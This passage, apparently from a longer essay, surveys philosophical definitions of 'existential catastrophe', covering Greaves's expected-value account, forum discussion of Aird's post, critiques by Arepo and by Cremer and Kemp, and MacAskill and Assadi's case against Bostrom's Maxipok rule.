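If people do overthrow the dictatorship, the expected value rises from 1 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event like this an "existential eucatastrophe", from Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They think the origin of life was probably one, because it may have greatly increased the expected value of the planet's future. Greaves finds the idea useful for the dictatorship case because it lets people say that the takeover was worth doing almost anything to avoid, given what they knew, and also that things turned out much better than they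 expected.

Greaves's preferred definition nevertheless brings back the word "permanent". It says that an existential catastrophe causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves adds the word to exclude an admittedly unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. They outnumber everyone we would expect to live after 2200, but they leave no descendants, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as the loss from extinction. Greaves would still rather leave this case out, because the cases people actually worry about affect the whole of the future.

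This doesn't necessarily bring back the problem with Bostrom's definition, because Greaves is concerned with how the expected loss is spread over time. A dictatorship from which humanity has a 1% chance of recovering lowers the expected value of every later period, so it can still count as an existential catastrophe even if people eventually overthrow it.

### Learning about a catastrophe

The test also requires a way to adjust the probabilities to account for an event. One could use the change in people's beliefs after the event, but this fails for extinction because nobody would be left to hold beliefs.

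Another option is conditioning, which means working out how likely everything else is given that the event has happened. Greaves illustrates the problem with this in a case called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, which only its inner circle knows at first, though everyone else later finds out.

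Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and that the discovery is only evidence of it. Conditioning on people's evidence gives a different answer. Suppose that their evidence first supports a 10% probability that the regime is permanent, and that the future is worth 0 if it is and 100 if it isn't. The expected value is 90. Given compelling evidence that the regime is permanent, that probability might rise to 99%, and the expected value would fall to 1. The discovery would then count as an existential catastrophe, because the loss of 89 is more than 90% of the original expected value.

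Greaves avoids this result with counterfactual imaging. One asks what would happen if people made the discovery, keeping the past as it was, rather than what the world is probably like given the discovery. To do this, one moves the probability of each possible world without the discovery to the worlds that might result if the discovery happened there. Finding evidence that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so if it wasn't permanent before, it still isn't, and the evidence is misleading. The probability of permanence therefore stays at 10%, the expected value stays at 90, and the discovery is not a catastrophe.

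The discovery could still cause damage of its own. If the news made the resistance give up, any resulting fall in the chance of recovery would count as such damage.

The difference between conditioning and imaging is familiar to philosophers from Newcomb's problem, in which a choice can be evidence of a good outcome without causing it. Greaves grants that someone could reasonably tolerate the result that conditioning gives. It wouldn't lead people to waste resources on preventing the discovery, because they plausibly can't make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely.

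Greaves uses evidential probabilities, which depend on how strongly the available evidence supports a claim, regardless of what people believe. This makes past events hard to classify. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, the probabilities in 2023 already reflect it. Supposing that it happened doesn't change them, so it seems not to count as a catastrophe. One solution is to use the probabilities from just before it happened.

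Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead have objective probabilities in mind. Greaves argues that these can't be the probabilities of fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1. They could be everyday chances, such as a coin's one-half chance of landing heads, or the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even". With such chances, the secret lock-in is a catastrophe when it happens and the discovery isn't, and imaging isn't needed to get this result. But this approach requires deciding which level of description the relevant chances come from, such as biology, psychology or social science. For this reason, Greaves leans slightly towards evidential probabilities.

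### Potential that nobody uses

In his post for Convergence Analysis, Aird promised two follow-ups, the first of which appeared four days later. The second was to explain how an existential catastrophe differs from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. Aird promised it again at the end of the first follow-up, but it does not seem to have been published. He had a draft called "Will humanity achieve its full potential, as long as existential catastrophe is prevented?", and commented that some effective altruists seemed very confident that the answer was yes, although he hadn't seen very strong arguments for this.

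Michael Dickens (2020) wrote about a similar possibility in *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*. In a disappointing future, humanity avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but never realises its potential. For example, the population might settle at around 10 billion, with everyone wealthy by today's standards, while wild animals continue to suffer and nobody moves to another planet. Dickens thinks it is debatable whether this would be an existential catastrophe. He treats it separately because people who try to reduce existential risk almost always focus on near-term extinction or global catastrophes.

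Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition compares the future with the most optimistic one we could reach, so failing to reach that future counts as a catastrophe. They find it more natural to talk about events. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, they would call this a missed eucatastrophe rather than a catastrophe lasting billions of years. Greaves similarly suggests that never settling space might not be an event, though an event that made settlement much less likely could still be an existential catastrophe.

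Aird's distinction is also hard to maintain if potential is the same as expected value. If humanity was never likely to use its opportunities well, its expected value was low from the start, so it had little potential to keep. Humanity can keep great potential and waste it only if potential is measured by the best future still possible or by what humanity would achieve if it acted well, and Greaves rejects both measures.

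## How has the post been used, and what do critics say of its vocabulary?

Aird's post drew little attention on the EA Forum. It has 39 points, which reflect readers' votes, and three comments. One comment is the objection to adding four words to Ord's definition. The others link to academic papers on the subject, including a critique of the "radical utopianism" behind the most prominent idea of existential risk. By comparison, the Venn diagrams Aird posted three months later have 81 points, and his database of existential risk estimates has 130.

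Nearly forty other posts and comments link to Aird's post for Convergence Analysis. That count is a poor measure of the post's influence, because more than a dozen of the linking items are older than the post, so someone must have added the links later. Four are comments on Aird's own page of short notes.

Aird himself used the post to correct a calculation. In July 2020 he commented on a forum post about the philanthropic discount rate, which is roughly how much less a donor should value giving next year than giving now. The calculation needed an annual probability of extinction, because one reason to give sooner is that humanity might go extinct before a later gift is made. But some of the estimates used from Aird's database were not of extinction. Ord's was for existential catastrophe, another was for the survival of present civilisation, and a third put global catastrophic risk at 0.2%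 a year.

Such figures are easy to confuse because they can be similar in size. Ord's estimate of one in six over a century is about 0.18% a year, close to the 0.2% for global catastrophes, although a global catastrophe can be a far smaller event. Aird warned that the resulting estimate of extinction risk might be too high. But if the discount rate should include every existential catastrophe, using sources that cover only extinction would make the rate too low.

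*Giving now vs later for existential risk* (2020), posted the following month, links to Aird's post and has a similar problem. It uses a highly simplified model to conclude that people should give now if and only if the probability of extinction exceeds the interest rate. It then estimates that probability by averaging figures from Aird's database, though it calls this naive.

In late 2021, someone asked on the forum how people would define "existential risk". Aird answered by quoting the conclusions of his 2020 post, which he said he had written to counter misconceptions about Ord's definition and to make it somewhat easier to apply.

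The same distinctions appear in recent academic work, but this doesn't show that the writers had read Aird. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, takes its definition of existential risk from Bostrom. It says it will discuss existential risks only where they relate to extinction, and so may use the two terms interchangeably. Aird advises against this, although the review's explicit warning should prevent most of the confusion. Kasirzadeh's paper on AI quotes Ord. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Assadi quote Bostrom's 2013 definition. Their reference list does not include Aird.

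### "Existential" and "unrecoverable"

In October 2022, a forum user called Arepo criticised longtermist terminology in general, including this vocabulary, and reused Aird's Venn diagrams to illustrate some of the concepts. Arepo called the post containing the diagrams helpful, but thought that the need for it, and the partial overlaps between the circles, showed how haphazardly the terms had developed. The criticism received 70 points and 13 comments, more than Aird's original post.

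Arepo finds "existential" an odd word for some of the cases it covers. A civilisation could last until the end of the universe and still count as an existential catastrophe if its people were much worse off than they might have been. Arepo would rather ask separately how long civilisation will last and how good life in it will be. A popular forum post from June 2022, which links to Aird's, similarly separates risks to the number of future individuals from risks to the quality of their lives.

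The word also misleads people who know the subject well. In a forum comment, MacAskill corrected someone who had equated 20 percentage points of existential risk with an 80% chance of survival. Humanity can survive an existential catastrophe, so the chance of survival could be higher than 80%.

Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about the word, but thinks the solution is to find a better name for the concept rather than do without a definition. She also suggests that the concept does concern the existence of something: a flourishing future. That defence is a little strained, since one could say the same about the loss of almost anything good.

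Arepo next considers a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies and never spreads to other planets. If everyone came to believe that adding more happy people doesn't make the world better, humanity might choose this future, and the spread of the belief could then count as an existential catastrophe. Arepo disagrees with the belief but doesn't think terminology should be biased against it. Aird's 2021 answer partly meets this objection. He says Ord's definition is deliberately neutral on whether staying on Earth forever would be an existential catastrophe. It would be one only if the correct moral view puts enough value on what humanity could do elsewhere.

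The term "unrecoverable" raises a separate problem. Ord thinks dystopias must eventually end, and that extinction or collapse would then be more likely than recovery. Bostrom suggests survivors of a collapse might be unable to rebuild because earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. Arepo argues that most of the loss in these cases comes from humanity dying out on Earth much earlier than it could have, so "premature extinction" already covers them.

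This works less well for Greaves's climate example, in which the population shrinks permanently but humanity doesn't die out any sooner. Arepo also allows an exception for a totalitarian government that rules until the heat death of the universe, but would class that as a question about quality of life.

There is no clear line between recoverable and unrecoverable states. Some people think that one serious setback would make it very unlikely that humanity ever settles the stars, and on some assumptions this is already unlikely. Arepo suggests that even the 2008 financial crisis may have made premature extinction slightly more likely. "Recovery" is also vague, since people use it for anything from restoring industry to restoring a space programme that could settle other worlds. A society that rebuilt its industry might still collapse again, perhaps many times.

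Arepo has a similar complaint about thresholds for global catastrophes. World output in 2022 was about 2.5 times its level 20 years earlier, so a $10 trillion loss around 2000 would have been about 2.5 times as large relative to the economy as the same loss in 2022.

Arepo wants people to compare events by their effect on expected value, and to reserve separate categories for things that differ in kind, like plants and animals, rather than in size, like mountains and hills. Under Greaves's definition, one can use expected value and still keep "existential catastrophe" as a category by accepting a somewhat arbitrary threshold, just as "mountain" is a useful word despite having no exact minimum height. But Arepo is right that someone choosing between two projects learns little from knowing which side of the threshold a disaster falls on. They need to know how much would be lost, how likely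 the disaster is, and how much each project would help.

A reader of Arepo's post thought that "humanity" and "future people" were more biased than any of these terms. Another pointed out that Ord explains what he means by "humanity". The first reader accepted this, but thought the word still makes people picture only humans, much as "mankind" can make them picture only men. Aird's phrase "humanity or its 'descendants'" doesn't solve this problem, since it leaves out other animals.

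### Whose values define the loss?

Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a more political objection in *Democratising Risk*, a book chapter that grew out of their 2021 paper of the same name. They criticise Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, on which Aird relies, and the alternative definition based on expected value. All of these define an existential catastrophe by the future value that would be lost, and Cremer and Kemp argue that this ties the study of existential risk to one group's idea of what is valuable.

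They call that group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, the view that there is value in people becoming more than human; total utilitarianism, the view that we should aim for the largest possible sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, which they say sometimes requires people to choose whatever would have the best effects on the far future.

Bostrom's classification is their clearest example because it depends on technological maturity. Under this classification, a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress and a nuclear war that soon killed everyone would both be existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it unintuitive to treat these as equivalent. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral views that includes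 utilitarianism. They acknowledge that a view's popularity doesn't show whether it is true, but think it is risky for a field concerned with all of humanity to rely on an unusual one.

Ord's definition appears more neutral. He proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and then take its time working out what its potential is, a period he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't identify threats to humanity's potential without already having some idea of what that potential is. They also doubt that Ord's examples are neutral. He counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, but someone who mainly values virtue, freedom or equality might not see why it must be one.

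Reducing the risk would also require choosing between values before the Long Reflection began. Cremer and Kemp mention Bostrom's argument that preventing some catastrophes might require extreme surveillance and policing everywhere. Some people would accept this for safety, while others would see it as a step towards another kind of catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp therefore propose to separate four subjects:

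- the ethics of human extinction;
- the ethics of different forms of society;
- the causes and probability of global catastrophes;
- the causes and probability of human extinction.

Researchers could then estimate the chance of extinction without first agreeing on what a good future would be. The separation might also make people less likely to confuse existential catastrophe with extinction, which Aird complains about. According to Cremer and Kemp, the media repeatedly report Ord's one in six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

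Aird's 2021 answer deals with moral disagreement differently. He says Ord's definition contains a "pointer" to whatever moral theories we find plausible, how plausible we find each one, and how we combine them. For example, the definition leaves open whether a future containing only strange but in some sense happy digital minds would be a catastrophe. A utilitarian and someone who cares most about freedom can therefore use the same definition but count different outcomes as catastrophes.

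This is a good answer to the charge that the definition is utilitarian, but it doesn't settle who gets to apply the definition. Cremer and Kemp respond to Ord's claim that a safer humanity will have time to think by asking who "we" are, and one could ask the same about the moral theories that "we" find plausible. A published probability of existential catastrophe depends on someone's answer to that question, whether or not the estimator states it.

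Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to Greaves that trying to avoid the problem with a definition free of value judgements might have advantages, partly because some scientific settings discourage explicitly evaluative language. Greaves isn't convinced, because she thinks scientists could leave the concept evaluative and separately study the events most likely to fall under it, such as a lock-in involving AI. A descriptive definition also wouldn't remove moral disagreement. People would agree on which events were existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they were. With an evaluative definition, they agree that existential catastrophes are very bad but disagree about which events qualify. Greaves doesn't think either situation is clearly better for discussion.

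The only purely descriptive definitions Greaves knows of are based on premature extinction, so they leave out permanent tyranny. Cremer and Kemp's division also has some difficulty with tyranny. It places the question of whether tyranny would be bad under the ethics of different societies, but the probability of tyranny is an empirical question, and a bloodless takeover might not count as a global catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most moral views would reject. Researchers could then estimate how likely each one is, much as Greaves recommends.

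### Does the category mislead people about priorities?

MacAskill and Assadi are mainly concerned with how people use the concept. They criticise Maxipok, Bostrom's rule that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. They argue that following this rule could lead people to neglect other ways of improving the long-term future, and could sometimes do harm.

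They divide the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x stands for the action, and b for a baseline in which one simply wastes the time or money. If the future after a catastrophe is worth nothing, the action changes expected value by

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

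The part before the plus sign is the action's "existential impact", which comes from making a catastrophe more or less likely. The rest is its "trajectory impact", which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

In their main example, small terrorist groups can make biological weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from them this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. Suppose this is the only risk, and that the future without a world government is worth 1 if humanity survives.

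| Choice | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The existential impact of the world government is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so the world government is the worse choice. It is still the better choice under maxipok, which is based only on the chance of survival. With the same 5% loss, the government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

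In Aird's terms, the 5% loss is a non-existential trajectory change, and he doesn't dismiss such changes as unimportant. The example therefore challenges Maxipok but not Aird's threshold. Still, someone who divides events into existential and non-existential might easily assume that the existential ones always matter more.

Maxipok would be a safer rule if nearly all possible futures were either very good or nearly worthless, whatever people did. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom himself has said that the concept of existential risk is less useful if many different futures are about equally likely and vary gradually in how good they are.

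One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation would keep improving until it was nearly as good as possible. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good but not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

Dichotomy might also be true if there is a limit to how good the future can be and a happy, peaceful society on Earth would already come close to it. But there doesn't seem to be a similar limit to how bad the future can be. A future with ten times as many people in agony seems roughly ten times as bad, so bad futures wouldn't all have values near zero.

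The best use of resources may also be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use, which would make a future without it nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. They warn against arguing for it from the fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, because people can deliberately make rare arrangements, as General Motors does when it builds working cars.

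Even if the best use were that much better, different groups might divide up space and use their shares differently. If one group controlled 30% of the resources and used them in the best way, the future could have about 30% of its possible value. A reader on the forum objected that with a vast number of groups, the differences might average out, leaving people little chance to change the total. In that case, preventing extinction before the division could still matter most.

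MacAskill and Assadi's argument also depends on smaller changes lasting, because temporary ones would matter much less than extinction. They think a lasting lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, might enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping exact copies of itself and checking that its goals hadn't changed. Groups that settled distant star systems might also be able to defend them against much stronger attackers, which would make the original division of space permanent.

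They recommend working on "grand challenges" instead of following Maxipok. A grand challenge is one where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The world government and the terrorist threat both qualify, since they reduce expected value by about 4% and about 1% respectively.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Ord's co-author on the 2015 paper, replied in forum comments, which appear in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. He objects to calling Maxipok false, because Bostrom presented it as at best a rule of thumb. Such a rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, he argues, and one should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with the alternatives. He directs this complaint mainly at Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, the shorter version of the argument, since the full article says it replaces Bostrom's principle with a more precise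 one.

The more precise version is that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure he would have accepted this even when he generally agreed with Maxipok. He thinks such a strong claim needs an implausibly strong form of Dichotomy.

He finds a weaker form more plausible. He suggests that most lock-ins that would predictably make the far future worse would leave it less than 10% as good as it would have been without them, which would make them existential catastrophes themselves. If the world government in the example had this effect, it would reduce the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from 99% to zero, and Maxipok would recommend against it.

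Cotton-Barratt offers this as an intuition and accepts exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't. His disagreement with MacAskill and Assadi is therefore partly about how common moderate losses like the 5% in their example would be. Before giving up Maxipok, he would also want practical guidance that works better, not just an example in which Maxipok fails.

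Another reader saw a political advantage in Maxipok. China, Russia and the United States might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals may avoid this difficulty because they only delay the decision. Countries could agree to a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, for example, without agreeing on how to divide them later.
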